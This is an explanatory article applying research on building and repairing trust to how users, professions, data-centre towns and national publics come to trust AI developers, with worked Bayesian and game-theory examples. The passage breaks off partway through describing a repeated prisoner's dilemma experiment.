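# How communities come to trust AI developers: what research on building and repairing trust predicts

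## What does it mean for a community to trust an AI developer?

AI developers, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google, are companies that train and release artificial intelligence models. People who use these models, compete with them for work or live beside the data centres that run them all depend on company decisions they mostly cannot see. Whether they are willing to depend on those decisions is a question of trust, which psychologists, management scholars and philosophers had studied for decades before ChatGPT was released. Most of their research concerns two people, or an employee and an employer. It describes trust as growing over repeated dealings, breaking, and sometimes being repaired. Whether the same pattern holds between a company and millions of strangers is much less settled.

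### Trust and its three grounds

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives a standard definition of trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to do something that matters to oneself, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Denise Rousseau and colleagues proposed a similar definition in 1998, quoted in the review *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006). They define trust as an intention to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of the other's intentions or behaviour. Both definitions require a positive expectation and something to lose. A person who pastes a medical history into a chatbot, believing that the company will not misuse it, trusts the company in this sense. Typing in a crossword clue requires hardly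 any trust because almost nothing is at stake.

Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation, which resemble it. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody will risk bringing him any. Fear of a third party can also produce cooperation without trust. If customers deal with a developer only because a regulator would punish it for cheating them, they have little need to trust it.

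People judge whether a party deserves trust on three grounds. *Ability* is skill in a particular domain. A programmer who has watched a company's models fix bugs correctly for months has good reason to trust its ability to build coding tools, but has learned very little about its ability to keep customer data secure. *Benevolence* is the belief that the other party wants to help the person trusting it, apart from any profit in doing so. A developer would show it by having its chatbot encourage a lonely teenager to log off and call a friend, even though this would reduce usage. Benevolence is hard for a company to establish, since a sceptic can nearly always find a commercial motive.

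*Integrity* means keeping to a set of principles that the trusting party finds acceptable, so the same conduct can raise trust in one community and lower it in another. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, which infuriated the Trump administration (Axios, 2026). Someone who agrees with those limits sees a company keeping its word under pressure, but someone who thinks a private firm has no business setting them would not credit it with integrity under this definition, because they see it as consistently following a bad principle.

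The three grounds for trust, ability, benevolence and integrity, can vary separately, and for AI companies they seem to. In *The AI Trust Report*, a study for the polling company Morning Consult, Laughlin (2026) gave 1,048 US adults a list of statements about American AI companies. About 24% agreed that the companies are innovative and their technology impressive. Only 13% agreed that the companies are sincerely interested in limiting the harms of their products, and 13% that they are upfront about limitations and risks. The statements match the three grounds only loosely, but, as one would guess, the one closest to ability drew the most agreement.

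In the 1995 model, trust also depends on how inclined a person is to trust others in general, which is a fairly stable trait. This trait matters most before the person knows anything about the other party. Two groups can therefore differ in how much they trust a new company even if it has treated them the same.

### Trustworthiness, reliance and distrust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the party being trusted. A community may therefore distrust a careful developer or trust a reckless one. A rise in trust is good news only if the developer deserves it, and surveys can't establish that because they measure only the community's attitude.

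Trust also differs from reliance. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes them by what happens when things go wrong, since a trusted friend who fails to come betrays us, while an alarm clock that fails to ring only disappoints us. People can rely on a product as they would an alarm clock while expecting nothing good of the firm behind it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in which 49% used AI chatbots, while about six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least close to a tenth of adults use the products of an industry in which they have little confidence. The true overlap is probably much larger. Ipsos' *People don’t trust AI tools, but use them anyway* describes the mood as a fatalistic "I use it anyway", with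 privacy the main concern.

Some people use AI without even deciding to. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which search engines show whether or not the user wants them. Mayer and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, argue that trust requires choosing to take a risk, and that a person who never considers an alternative has not made that choice. By that definition, reading a summary just because it appears does not show trust, so usage figures cannot be used to measure it.

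Distrust is more than a low level of trust, since a person may simply have no view. Lewicki and colleagues describe a model in which low trust involves hesitancy and a lack of hope, while high distrust involves fear, scepticism and vigilance. In this model, a person can trust a party on some things and distrust it on others, so a question about trust should specify what the party is trusted to do. An older approach, which they also review, treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale.

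The choice affects how to read polls. A common summary is net trust, the share of respondents who trust a party minus the share who distrust it, in percentage points. In Laughlin's figures for March and April 2026, Meta AI and Anthropic both score +8. For Meta AI, 38% of US adults trusted the brand and 30% distrusted it. For Anthropic, the shares were 17% and 9%, and 73% had no opinion. Because most Americans have formed a view of Meta AI but not of Anthropic, a scandal would probably affect the two scores differently.

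*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) treats distrust as a response that circumstances can justify, so it does not always need correcting. When a community becomes wary of a developer that has behaved badly, it has learned something true about that developer.

### Four objects of trust

Someone who says they trust AI could mean that they trust a particular model's answers, the developer that made the model, the AI industry as a whole, or the rules that govern the industry. Similarly, as *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* points out, taking a prescribed drug requires some trust in the doctor, the companies that produce the drug, and the systems of care and control around both.

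People trust the four objects to different degrees. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 46% of people across 47 countries are willing to trust AI systems, and that people in every country have more faith in the systems' technical ability than in their safety or their effect on society. A reputation ranking of America's 100 most visible brands, published by Axios in May 2026, has Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th, so an overall opinion of "AI companies" can hide large differences between firms. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with a global average of 54%.

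These attitudes can also predict opposite views on regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023 that asked separately about trust in government, AI companies and AI technologies. People who trusted government more were more likely to favour regulating AI, while people who trusted the companies or the technologies more were less likely to support restrictions. Combining the answers into a single "trust in AI" score would have obscured both relationships.

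Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, call trust in a system's competence, in technology companies and in regulators "not interchangeable". They suggest two ways trust in institutions might affect opinion about AI: people may welcome AI because they trust institutions to steer it, or because they distrust the humans now in charge and imagine a machine as the cleaner alternative. They cannot determine which mechanism is at work from their data on 40,960 respondents in the World Values Survey, though they cite an experiment on content moderation in which distrust of humans increased trust in AI. If the second mechanism is common, a person could trust a model because they distrust companies, including the one that made it.

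### Which communities

Here, a community is a group whose members share information and a stake in an AI developer's conduct. Four kinds of community matter most, and they differ in what they can observe about the developer and in what trusting it would mean.

Everyday users have direct experience, often a lot of it. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and 20% use them for medical advice. These users show their trust through what they hand over and what they act on, and they can usually stop using the product.

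Members of a profession have experience with AI tools and the skill to check their output. Programmers are the clearest example, because they can see whether code runs and they share their experiences with each other. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) stresses that both trust and trustworthiness depend on the task, so a programmer may trust an assistant to draft tests but not to work on the payment system.

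Communities that host data centres are in a different position, because residents may never have used a chatbot. They know the company through a construction site, their electricity bills, and what it promised at planning meetings. Trusting the company means accepting those promises before anyone can check them. Once the site is running, residents remain exposed to its effects whether or not they trust the company.

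National publics are the largest group and have the least first-hand knowledge of developers. Most of their information comes from news, politics and acquaintances. Their willingness to be vulnerable shows mainly in their political views about how much freedom the law should leave developers. The four groups overlap, since a programmer may also vote and live next to a data centre.

### From private judgements to a shared reputation

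Strictly speaking, only individuals hold attitudes, so to speak of a community's trust we need to explain how individual judgements combine. Gillespie and Dietz (2009) do this in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, where they extend the concepts of ability, benevolence and integrity to whole organisations. In their account, each person first forms their own perception of an organisation's trustworthiness. As people interact and their impressions accumulate, these perceptions can also form a shared reputation that already exists when newcomers arrive.

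Cues about an organisation's trustworthiness come from six sources. Four are internal: leadership and management, culture, strategy, and structures and procedures. The two external sources are the rules that constrain the organisation and its existing public reputation. External rules can produce trust "by proxy", when people trust a company because they trust whoever oversees it. That oversight can also fail, as when the auditor Arthur Andersen colluded in the fraud at the energy company Enron.

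This account is harder to apply to AI developers. Gillespie and Dietz wrote about employees, who know their employer from the inside, but most of a country's public has no inside knowledge of an AI developer. Mayer and colleagues proposed that integrity matters most at the start of a relationship, because third parties can report on it, while evidence of benevolence has to come from direct dealings. People who never deal with a developer stay at that early stage, so second-hand reports about its honesty might dominate their judgement indefinitely.

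The second difficulty is that, in the 2009 account, an organisation shows its trustworthiness through the repeated conduct of its members, but chatbot users almost never interact with anyone at the company. They interact with the model, and it is an open question whether they count its behaviour as the company's.

AI developers can also have different reputations among different groups in the same community. Laughlin found that net trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly was +11 among Americans earning over $100,000 and −22 among those earning under $50,000, so an average of the two would not describe either group.

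Gillespie and Dietz also warn against applying findings about trust between two people directly to organisations. In the typical experiment, one person lets another down in private and then offers a single apology or denial. An organisation's failure happens in public, many people share the blame, and the response goes through several stages over months or years.

### Five predictions

A breach is conduct that falls short of what the trusting party expected. It is a competence breach if people attribute it to a lack of skill, and an integrity breach if they attribute it to dishonesty or broken principles. The research on trust yields five predictions about AI developers that evidence could disprove.

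1. Good experience raises trust step by step. People extend a little trust, see how it goes and then extend more. Lewicki and colleagues find this picture in much of the work on experimental games, along with a steep fall when the other player stops cooperating. It would count against the prediction if people whose dealings with a developer had gone well trusted it no more after two years than after two weeks. A gap between users and non-users proves little either way, since trusting people are likelier to sign up in the first place.

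2. Breaches of integrity cost more trust than breaches of competence. A fault that engineers missed should do less damage than a fault that executives knew about and hid. Equal losses from the two, for harms of similar size, would count against this. The test is easy to spoil, because one community may see bungling where another sees a lie, and a researcher who classifies the breach after looking at the trust figures can make the prediction come true every time.

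3. Early breaches do more lasting harm than late ones. At the start there is little good conduct to set against the bad. If trust recovered equally well whenever the breach came, the prediction would be wrong. It would be more wrong still if late breaches left the deeper mark, which is not far-fetched: a customer of ten years has more to feel betrayed about.

4. Repair needs costly, checkable reform as well as words. Trust repair is any rise in trust above its level just after a breach, and it is complete when trust is back where it was before. Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem (2015), in *Repairing trust in organizations and institutions*, caution that people may take an apology without substantive action for "cheap talk". The prediction fails if apologies alone restore trust as fully and for as long as apologies with reform behind them, or if trust drifts back with neither because people forget.

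5. Trust earned by a product passes to its maker. The general name for such a passage, from one party to another, is trust transference. Bachmann and colleagues count it among six mechanisms for restoring trust, and discuss a case in which the standing of impartial inquiry leaders helped to re-legitimise Britain's audit industry. The step from a model to the company behind it is a different one. It would count against the prediction if the same people came to trust a model's answers more while their trust in its developer stayed flat or fell. A developer could then supply years of good answers and gain nothing from them in reputation.

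## How does trust grow through repeated dealings?

Theories of how trust grows differ on where it starts and how much each good dealing adds. Roy Lewicki and colleagues review a theory that he and Barbara Bunker proposed in the mid-1990s, in which a relationship begins with trust based on calculation. Each side weighs what it could gain by cheating against the benefits of staying in the relationship and the harm to its reputation if word got round.

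Trust from knowledge develops once people have dealt with each other often enough, and in enough different circumstances, to predict each other's behavior. In a few relationships, trust from shared identity follows. The two sides come to want the same things, so either can safely act for the other.

In many relationships trust stops growing early, and there may be nothing wrong with that. A customer needs only clean clothes at a fair price from a dry cleaner. A client may trust a stockbroker largely because securities law limits what the broker can do. Most people's dealings with an AI developer probably resemble these, so even years of use are unlikely to produce anything like friendship.

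The evidence for the stages is patchy. In an early test, questionnaire items separated into three kinds of trust, but results for trust based on knowledge were inconsistent. In later studies, the items for trust based on calculation did not form a consistent measure across different kinds of relationship, so the researchers dropped them. One of those studies followed relationships over time and found that trust develops. All of this research concerns people who know each other.

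According to the review, a relationship's maturity also depends on how often people deal with each other, for how long, and over how wide a range of matters. People who deal with each other often, but only on one narrow matter, learn little about anything else.

### Strangers who trust at once

Trust does not start from nothing, since strangers often trust each other. In a 1995 experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, participants risked money on a stranger with little sign that the stranger would return any of it. Roderick Kramer's survey of business students found high trust among people with no history together. McKnight, Cummings and Chervany set out to explain such findings in 1998. As Lewicki and colleagues summarise their argument, early trust comes from a general disposition to trust, institutions that protect people against bad behaviour, and quick judgements from first impressions.

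Members of surgical teams and cockpit crews also trust each other enough to begin work, even if they have never met, because each knows what a surgeon or a co-pilot is trained to do. *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* distinguishes this from the trust that experience builds, which would explain how trust can start high and also grow slowly.

Strangers can also start with distrust, because the other party has a bad reputation or seems like an outsider. Early trust, by contrast, lets them learn later whether the other party is trustworthy. Lloyd Strickland argued in 1958 that people have to act as if someone were trustworthy to give that person a chance to show it. A programmer who never uses an AI tool on real code will never find out how well it works on that code.

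### What a clean record proves

Researchers who study trust through experimental games describe people as roughly Bayesian, meaning that they start with a belief about the other party and revise it after each dealing. A small model shows how much good conduct should change that belief.

Suppose a company is equally likely to be reliable and never cheat, or to be an opportunist that cheats in 5% of dealings. A customer deals with it 20 times without being cheated. A reliable company would certainly produce that record, while an opportunist would produce it with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the company is reliable rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 0.95²⁰), or about 0.74.

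Twenty good dealings raise the customer's confidence only a little, and it takes 58 to reach 95%. Each good dealing is weak evidence because an opportunist would have behaved well on most of those occasions too. The table shows how strongly the customer's confidence depends on the opportunist's habits. Each figure is the probability that the company is reliable, starting from even odds.

| How often an opportunist cheats | After 5 clean dealings | After 20 | After 100 |
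|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of dealings | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 5% of dealings | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 30% of dealings | 0.86 | 0.999 | over 0.999 |

A hundred clean dealings with a company that would rarely have cheated anyway are worth less than five with one that would have cheated often. (The model also makes a single proven cheat decisive, since a reliable company never cheats. How much weight people actually give to bad news is a separate matter.)

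The starting belief matters at least as much as the record. Someone who begins 90% confident that the company is reliable reaches 96% after 20 clean dealings, while someone who begins at 10% reaches only 24%. This makes it harder to test whether good experience raises trust. Among people who trusted a developer from the start, trust has little room to rise, so a survey that finds almost no change could still fit the model.

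The customer also has to be able to see cheating. If half of an opportunist's cheating goes unnoticed, 20 apparently clean dealings raise the probability only to about 0.62, roughly the same as ten dealings in which any cheating would be visible. A user can easily spot a wrong answer about a recipe but can't see whether a company has kept a conversation it promised to delete.

Members of a community should learn about the quality of a model's answers faster by pooling their experience, since different users try different things. They learn much less about the company's integrity this way, because a decision to break a promise about data applies to everyone at once. A million conversations without incident under one data policy may therefore count as only one good dealing with the company.

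### Starting small

The updating model assumes that an opportunist cheats at random, but a real one would choose when to cheat. The economics of "starting small" helps address this problem. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) analyses firms that place a trial order or run a pilot project with a supplier in a developing country before committing to a large order. If the supplier fails, the buyer has lost little.

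A simple calculation shows when a supplier, or any other company, will honor a customer's trust. Suppose the company earns c in every period in which it behaves well, but can instead betray the customer once for a gain of b, after which the relationship ends. If it values each period's earnings at a fraction d of the previous period's, behaving well forever is worth c + dc + d²c + … = c/(1−d). The company will behave well if that is at least b.

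If c = 1, b = 4 and d = 0.8, keeping faith is worth 1/(1−0.8) = 5 and betrayal is worth 4, so the company keeps faith. Suppose the stake then triples for a single period because a customer hands over an unusually valuable job. Betrayal in that period earns 12, while keeping faith earns 3 immediately and 0.8 × 5 = 4 from later periods, for a total of 7, so the company betrays the customer. With these numbers, any one-off stake more than a third above normal is enough to end a relationship that would otherwise have lasted for ever.

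If the stakes tripled permanently, the company would still behave well, because behaving well would be worth 15 and betrayal 12. But this holds only because both rewards grew in proportion. If the larger stakes double what the company earns by behaving well but triple what it gains by betrayal, behaving well is worth 10 and betrayal 12, so the company betrays.

The prospect of higher stakes also changes how a company behaves beforehand. A company that would gain 6 from betrayal is an opportunist, since 6 is more than 5, and at a steady stake it cheats straight away. If it knows that the stake will triple next period, it does better to wait, because one period of good conduct followed by a tripled betrayal is worth 1 + 0.8 × 18 = 15.4. While it waits, its record is identical to an honest company's.

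Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, analyse this trade-off in a game where the trusting side sets the stake without knowing how much the other would gain by betrayal. They derive how fast the stake can grow before an opportunist would rather behave well now and cheat later. For the opportunist above, the limit is about 4% per period.

In one of their worked examples, about 38% of the possible partners are good types, who would never cheat if the stake stayed constant, and the rest are opportunists. These numbers are consistent with very different patterns of behaviour. In one, every opportunist cheats in the first period. In another, no opportunist cheats until the stake reaches its maximum in period 30, so a customer in period 29 has never been cheated but still hasn't learned anything about which type the partner is.

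Hua and Watson argue that neither pattern is stable. If all the opportunists had left in the first period, the customer would want to skip straight to the highest stake, and opportunists who foresaw this would have stayed. If they were all waiting for period 30, the customer would want to stall just before it. In stable patterns, the stake rises gradually to its maximum, and the opportunists with the most to gain from betrayal, who are in effect the least patient, leave first.

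Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* studies the best arrangements open to two partners who are each unsure of the other. Under these arrangements, good and bad types separate quickly, and good types can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. Separation is slower when the partners can keep revising the plan, so the customer's ability to stick to a plan matters.

Experiments give some support to starting small. In *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) had pairs of participants play a prisoner's dilemma twice. In each stage, a player could keep some tokens or give them to the partner, who received three times as many. The pair earned the most if both gave, but each player earned more by keeping the tokens. The total at stake was fixed, but the share saved for the second stage varied. In some sessions a computer chose this split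 at random, and in others the players proposed it. Players changed partners after every two-stage game, so they could not build a reputation.

Pairs earned most when they saved roughly 65% of the stakes for the second stage, whoever chose the split. This made the second stage nearly twice as large as the first, a modest step up. According to the theory behind the experiment, a bigger step does worse because even selfish players cooperate in a tiny first stage, where they risk almost nothing, so their cooperation predicts little about what they will do when the stakes are higher.

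Players gradually discovered this themselves. In the 20-game sessions, the share who on average proposed starting small rose from 36% in the first six games to 54% in the last six. Over the last ten games, pairs also earned about 10% more when players proposed the split than when the computer did. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that players took a partner's proposal as a clue to their character. In those later games, players who could tell that their partner had also proposed a fairly even split were much more likely to cooperate in the first stage than players whose partner had proposed a very different split from their own.

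In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) tested longer relationships with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. A sender could offer no, low, medium or high trust, and a receiver could honour the offer or cheat. After each round, the relationship had a 75% chance of continuing. Depending on the version of the game, 54% to 69% of senders opened with low trust, as the theory predicts.

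In the first round of the basic version, human receivers honoured 59% of low-trust offers, 29% of medium ones and 24% of high ones. The computer paired people at random, so the receivers facing high offers were probably no less trustworthy by character than the others, but they had more to gain by cheating. A sender who saw only how receivers treated low offers would have badly overestimated how often they honoured high ones. The drop from low to high offers was smaller in a version where cooperation paid senders less.

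Caution could also reduce the gains from cooperation. Kartal and colleagues compared this game with one in which senders could choose only high trust or none. In the basic version, pairs captured 46% of the possible gains in the all-or-nothing game, compared with 33% when senders could start small. Starting small did better only when the experimenters lowered senders' returns from cooperation and programmed three of every eight receivers to always cheat. If most partners are decent, a long trial period mostly delays the benefits. *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban and Rigdon, 2008) also compared small, growing investments with the alternatives and reported mixed results.

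### When the stakes keep rising

Suppose an AI developer's first model drafts emails, its next one sends them, and a later one runs a company's payroll. At each step, customers have a longer record to judge the developer by, but that record comes from a time when the developer had less to gain by letting them down. Years of well-drafted emails are poor evidence of whether the developer would tell anyone about a serious flaw it found in the payroll system a week before launch.

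A record of past dealings is better evidence of ability than of integrity. A firm can't fake a skill for long, and a trial order shows whether a supplier can do that kind of work, though larger jobs may demand skills the trial didn't require. Integrity is easier to fake because a dishonest firm gives up little by behaving honestly when it has little to gain from cheating. A community could therefore be right to trust a developer's engineering more with every release, yet have learned almost nothing about its honesty.

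Low stakes screen out impatient opportunists, such as a start-up that sells its users' data in its first year, but not a well-funded company that can wait. In this model, a company that values the future enough is not an opportunist, because good conduct is in its interest. But it may become less patient. In the example where betrayal earns 4, the company keeps faith as long as d is at least 0.75. A rival about to take its market, or investors about to pull out, could push d below that level, and customers could not foresee this from the company's past conduct.

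The calculation also assumes that betrayal ends the relationship, but many users of AI products may complain but stay. If customers leave for a while and then return as though nothing had happened, betrayal in that example is unprofitable only if they stay away for at least seven periods. If a community forgives sooner, the developer has little reason to honor its trust.

A clean record can still be useful evidence, depending on how likely an opportunist would be to produce the same one, and outside checks can change that likelihood. Say an inspector examines a developer's internal test results and would catch an opportunist 30% of the time. Five clean inspections would raise the probability that the developer is reliable from 0.5 to 0.86, a larger increase than 20 ordinary clean dealings produced. Honesty that goes against the company's short-term interests is also informative. If a reliable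 developer would always delay a launch over a failed safety test, and an opportunist would do so one time in five, a single such delay raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.83.

Close monitoring can also make it harder to judge whether someone is trustworthy. Strickland found that managers who watched workers closely learned little about the workers' trustworthiness, since the workers had hardly any freedom to misbehave. Likewise, a developer's good behavior under constant inspection shows mainly that inspection works. That may be enough for a community that can count on the inspections continuing. Surprise inspections and reviews of decisions the developer made unsupervised are better evidence of what it would do on its own.

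Gradual release also helps. If each model is only a little more powerful than the last, the developer's record comes from conditions close to the new ones, and a failure does less damage. Choosing to go slowly may also reveal something about a developer's character, as the players in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues seem to have believed. But an opportunist can release slowly too, particularly if it expects to gain far more later.

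The harder problem is that the trusting side has only limited control over the pace of AI development. In Hua and Watson's game that side decides when to raise the stake, but an AI developer decides how capable its next model will be, and competition gives it reason to hurry. Individual users keep some control, since they can let a new model draft messages for a year before it sends any, and programmers can open a system to it one part at a time. A national public can slow things down only through law, and a town that has approved a data centre can't reduce its stake once the building is up.

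## Why can one breach outweigh a long good record?

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) argued that trust grows slowly but "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". He was trying to explain why societies quarrel so much over hazardous technologies. He saw the quarrels as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that keep destroying trust, rather than as a result of public ignorance.

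To test the idea, Slovic and his colleagues gave 103 people 45 pieces of imaginary news about the managers of a nuclear power plant and asked how each would change their trust. Slovic published only the share of people who gave the most extreme answers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reports the averages on the full scale, from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, and good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records and employees drunk on the job were among the most damaging items. The most helpful item was a local board with the authority to close the plant.

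That gap is clear but much smaller than the quotation suggests. Bad news counted about one and a half times as much as good news, so if the effects add up, two average pieces of good news outweigh one average piece of bad news.

Slovic had several reasons for expecting bad events to affect trust more than good ones. A lie or an accident is a definite event, while good conduct is hard to count. He asked how many good events one day's safe operation of a nuclear plant represents. A chatbot company that keeps its users' data private for a year has the same difficulty, because nothing happens that a newspaper could report. People also pay more attention to bad news and may find it easier to believe. In an experiment by Siegrist and Cvetkovich, participants were more willing to trust a message that a food colouring was harmful than one that it was safe.

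Slovic's participants only guessed how they would react, but studies in which people experience a breach also find that trust falls steeply and only partly recovers. In *The paradoxical decline and growth of trust*, players of a trust game decided how much money to give a partner. They cut the amount by about 20.6 units when the partner stopped playing fairly and raised it by only 10.8 when fair play resumed, though it then kept climbing slowly. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, civilians worked with a simulated drone. Their average trust fell from 4.45 to 2.73 after the drone gave wrong advice, then rose to 3.29, regaining about a third of the loss, even though some of the drones apologised.

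### Who hears the news, and what kind it is

Nuclear power was an awkward choice for testing Slovic's claim, because many people already disliked it. Bad news may have affected them more than good news just because it matched what they already thought.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tried to tell the two explanations apart by surveying 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, which most of the British public opposed. Bad news again had the larger effect overall. But people with clear views for or against the technology interpreted events to fit those views, so much of the gap probably came from the number of opponents in the sample. Among people with no strong view either way, bad news still had the larger effect. Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right.

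White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, varied the industry instead. They wrote six items of good news and six of bad, and told participants they were about either nuclear power or pharmaceuticals, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power. For pharmaceuticals, good news tended to raise trust more than bad news lowered it. Eiser and White describe a similar reversal in work with others, when the topic changed from food colourings to vitamins.

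The effect on trust also depends on the kind of news. White and Eiser sorted Slovic's 45 items into single events, such as an accident at a plant in another state, and policies, such as careful selection and training of staff, and compared the two. They then repeated the comparison with newly written items. The table shows the average size of the change in trust in nuclear managers, whether trust rose or fell.

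| News about a nuclear plant | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Slovic's items: events (scale to 7) | 2.50 | 5.10 |
| Slovic's items: policies (scale to 7) | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| New items: events (scale to 3) | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| New items: policies (scale to 3) | 1.69 | 1.68 |

With the new items, a good policy raised trust as much as a bad one lowered it. White and Eiser's explanation is that a policy reveals more about the managers than one good deed does, because it covers many occasions. A developer should therefore gain more trust from a rule letting outsiders stop any launch than from a story about one launch it delayed. But the participants took the policies as fact, while the public usually hears about a company's policies from the company.

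Some mistakes even raise trust. In *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, White and Eiser (2006) described eight events to participants, varying whether a danger was real, whether managers treated it as real, and whether they were open about what had happened. In one event, managers at a nuclear plant shut down operations and warned residents, but the cause turned out to be a faulty warning system. This raised trust in them more than openly dealing with a real danger did. Overall, whether the managers' decision was correct made no significant difference to trust, but openness made a large one. The open events raised trust by 0.22 points on average, and the closed ones lowered it by 0.80.

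Only one of the eight events seriously damaged trust, and in that one managers missed a real danger and then weren't open about it. Trust fell much less when a storage tank leaked toxic material and managers admitted that they had been wrong to ignore its corrosion. *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers* (White and Johnson, 2010) pooled seven studies by two research teams and found that managers' openness, caution and skill at telling danger from safety all affected trust.

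Each participant judged single events, so these results don't show that false alarms are an easy way to keep gaining trust. People would presumably stop trusting a developer that announced a dangerous flaw every month and found each time that there was none.

### What one act reveals

Part of the asymmetry may come from what people infer from a single act. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) draws on Reeder and Brewer's 1979 theory. According to the theory, people assume that a skilled person sometimes does badly, through lack of effort or bad luck, but that an unskilled person cannot do well at something hard. They therefore treat one success as good evidence of skill and one failure as weak evidence against it.

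People give bad behaviour more weight than good when they judge honesty, but do the reverse when they judge competence. They expect an honest person not to cheat in any situation. A dishonest person may cheat or behave well, depending on the incentives and who is watching, so good behaviour is weak evidence of honesty. Kim and colleagues give the example of an employee who steals once and is seen as an embezzler even if years pass without another theft. A batter who hits one home run, however, is seen as a home-run hitter even if he strikes out afterwards. Kim and colleagues use this difference to explain when an apology works better than a denial.

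Bayes' rule lets us illustrate the theory with numbers. Suppose that skilled parties succeed at a hard task 60% of the time and unskilled ones 5%, and that honest parties lie 1% of the time and dishonest ones 20%. Someone who starts with even odds that a party is skilled, and even odds that it is honest, should then revise those beliefs as follows.

| What the person sees | Chance if skilled or honest | Chance if unskilled or dishonest | Probability of skill or honesty afterwards |
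|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a hard task | 60% | 5% | 0.92 |
| Failure at a hard task | 40% | 95% | 0.30 |
| An honest act | 99% | 80% | 0.55 |
| A lie | 1% | 20% | 0.05 |

Each honest act multiplies the odds that a party is honest by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, and each lie divides them by 20. Fourteen honest acts raise the probability of honesty from 0.5 to 0.95, and one lie returns it to 0.5. If honest parties lied only once in a thousand occasions, a lie would cancel about 24 honest acts. So a single breach can outweigh a long good record even when people weigh bad news rationally, as long as they think honest parties hardly ever lie. When people are judging skill instead, about three failures cancel one success.

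However, the skill figures assume that the task is hard. Suppose that a competent company leaves its customers' files open to the internet in 1% of years, and an incompetent one in 20%. These are the same numbers as for lying, so one such failure lowers the probability that the company is competent from 0.5 to 0.05. The prediction that breaches of integrity reduce trust more than breaches of competence should therefore hold best when the company was attempting something difficult. People may forgive a company whose new model fails at advanced mathematics, but not if it leaves a database unsecured.

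The theory works less well for ordinary behaviour. Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues (2017), in *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, asked people in Italy and the United States how often someone with a moderate trait would act against it. Participants thought a fair person was more likely to behave unfairly than an unfair person was to behave fairly, the reverse of the theory's claim about extreme cases. Suppose honest parties slightly distort the truth 20% of the time and dishonest ones 60%. If the probability that someone is honest starts at 0.5, catching them in a distortion lowers it only to 0.25, while a truthful answer raises it to 0.67.

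*Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* (Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund, 2017) also found no asymmetry between good and bad everyday acts. In the first experiment, 72 students learned about eight imaginary neighbours through ten behaviours each, shown one at a time, such as helping an old lady who fell or falsely blaming a late bus. On a scale of 100, ratings of the mostly warm neighbours rose by 19 points and ratings of the mostly cold ones fell by 22, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment, on competence, the changes were 18 and 20 points. A single act therefore probably has to be serious to outweigh a long record. Falsifying safety tests might be serious enough, while people would more likely average an over-optimistic product announcement with the rest of a developer's record.

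People seem to learn about AI systems in a similar way, adjusting their trust most in response to the most informative evidence. *Learning to Trust* (2026) studied how people learn how far to believe an AI's stated confidence. When the AI was overconfident, participants adjusted their general trust in it more after its errors than after its correct answers, with estimated learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29. In another condition the pattern reversed, with rates of 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after correct answers. A fixed bias towards bad news would not produce that reversal. Participants were judging a system's answers, so the experiment does not show how they would have judged the company that built it.

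### Early and late breaches

In the calculation above, fourteen honest acts and one lie leave a person at even odds whether the lie comes first or last. Psychologists have had reasons to expect order to matter, in either direction. A late breach might do more damage because there is more trust to lose, or an early one might because first impressions last.

In *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot*, Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008) tested this with a prisoner's dilemma repeated over many rounds. The 138 students in their first experiment thought they were playing another person, but their partner was a computer program. The program defected (refused to cooperate) twice in a row, either at the start, after five cooperative rounds or after ten. It then cooperated for 30 rounds whatever the student did. In a control group, it never defected. When ten rounds remained, the students learned that the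 game would soon end, which makes cooperation riskier because there is less time to punish a partner who defects. A second experiment repeated the design with 108 students and added questions about their feelings and impressions during the game. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the last ten rounds.

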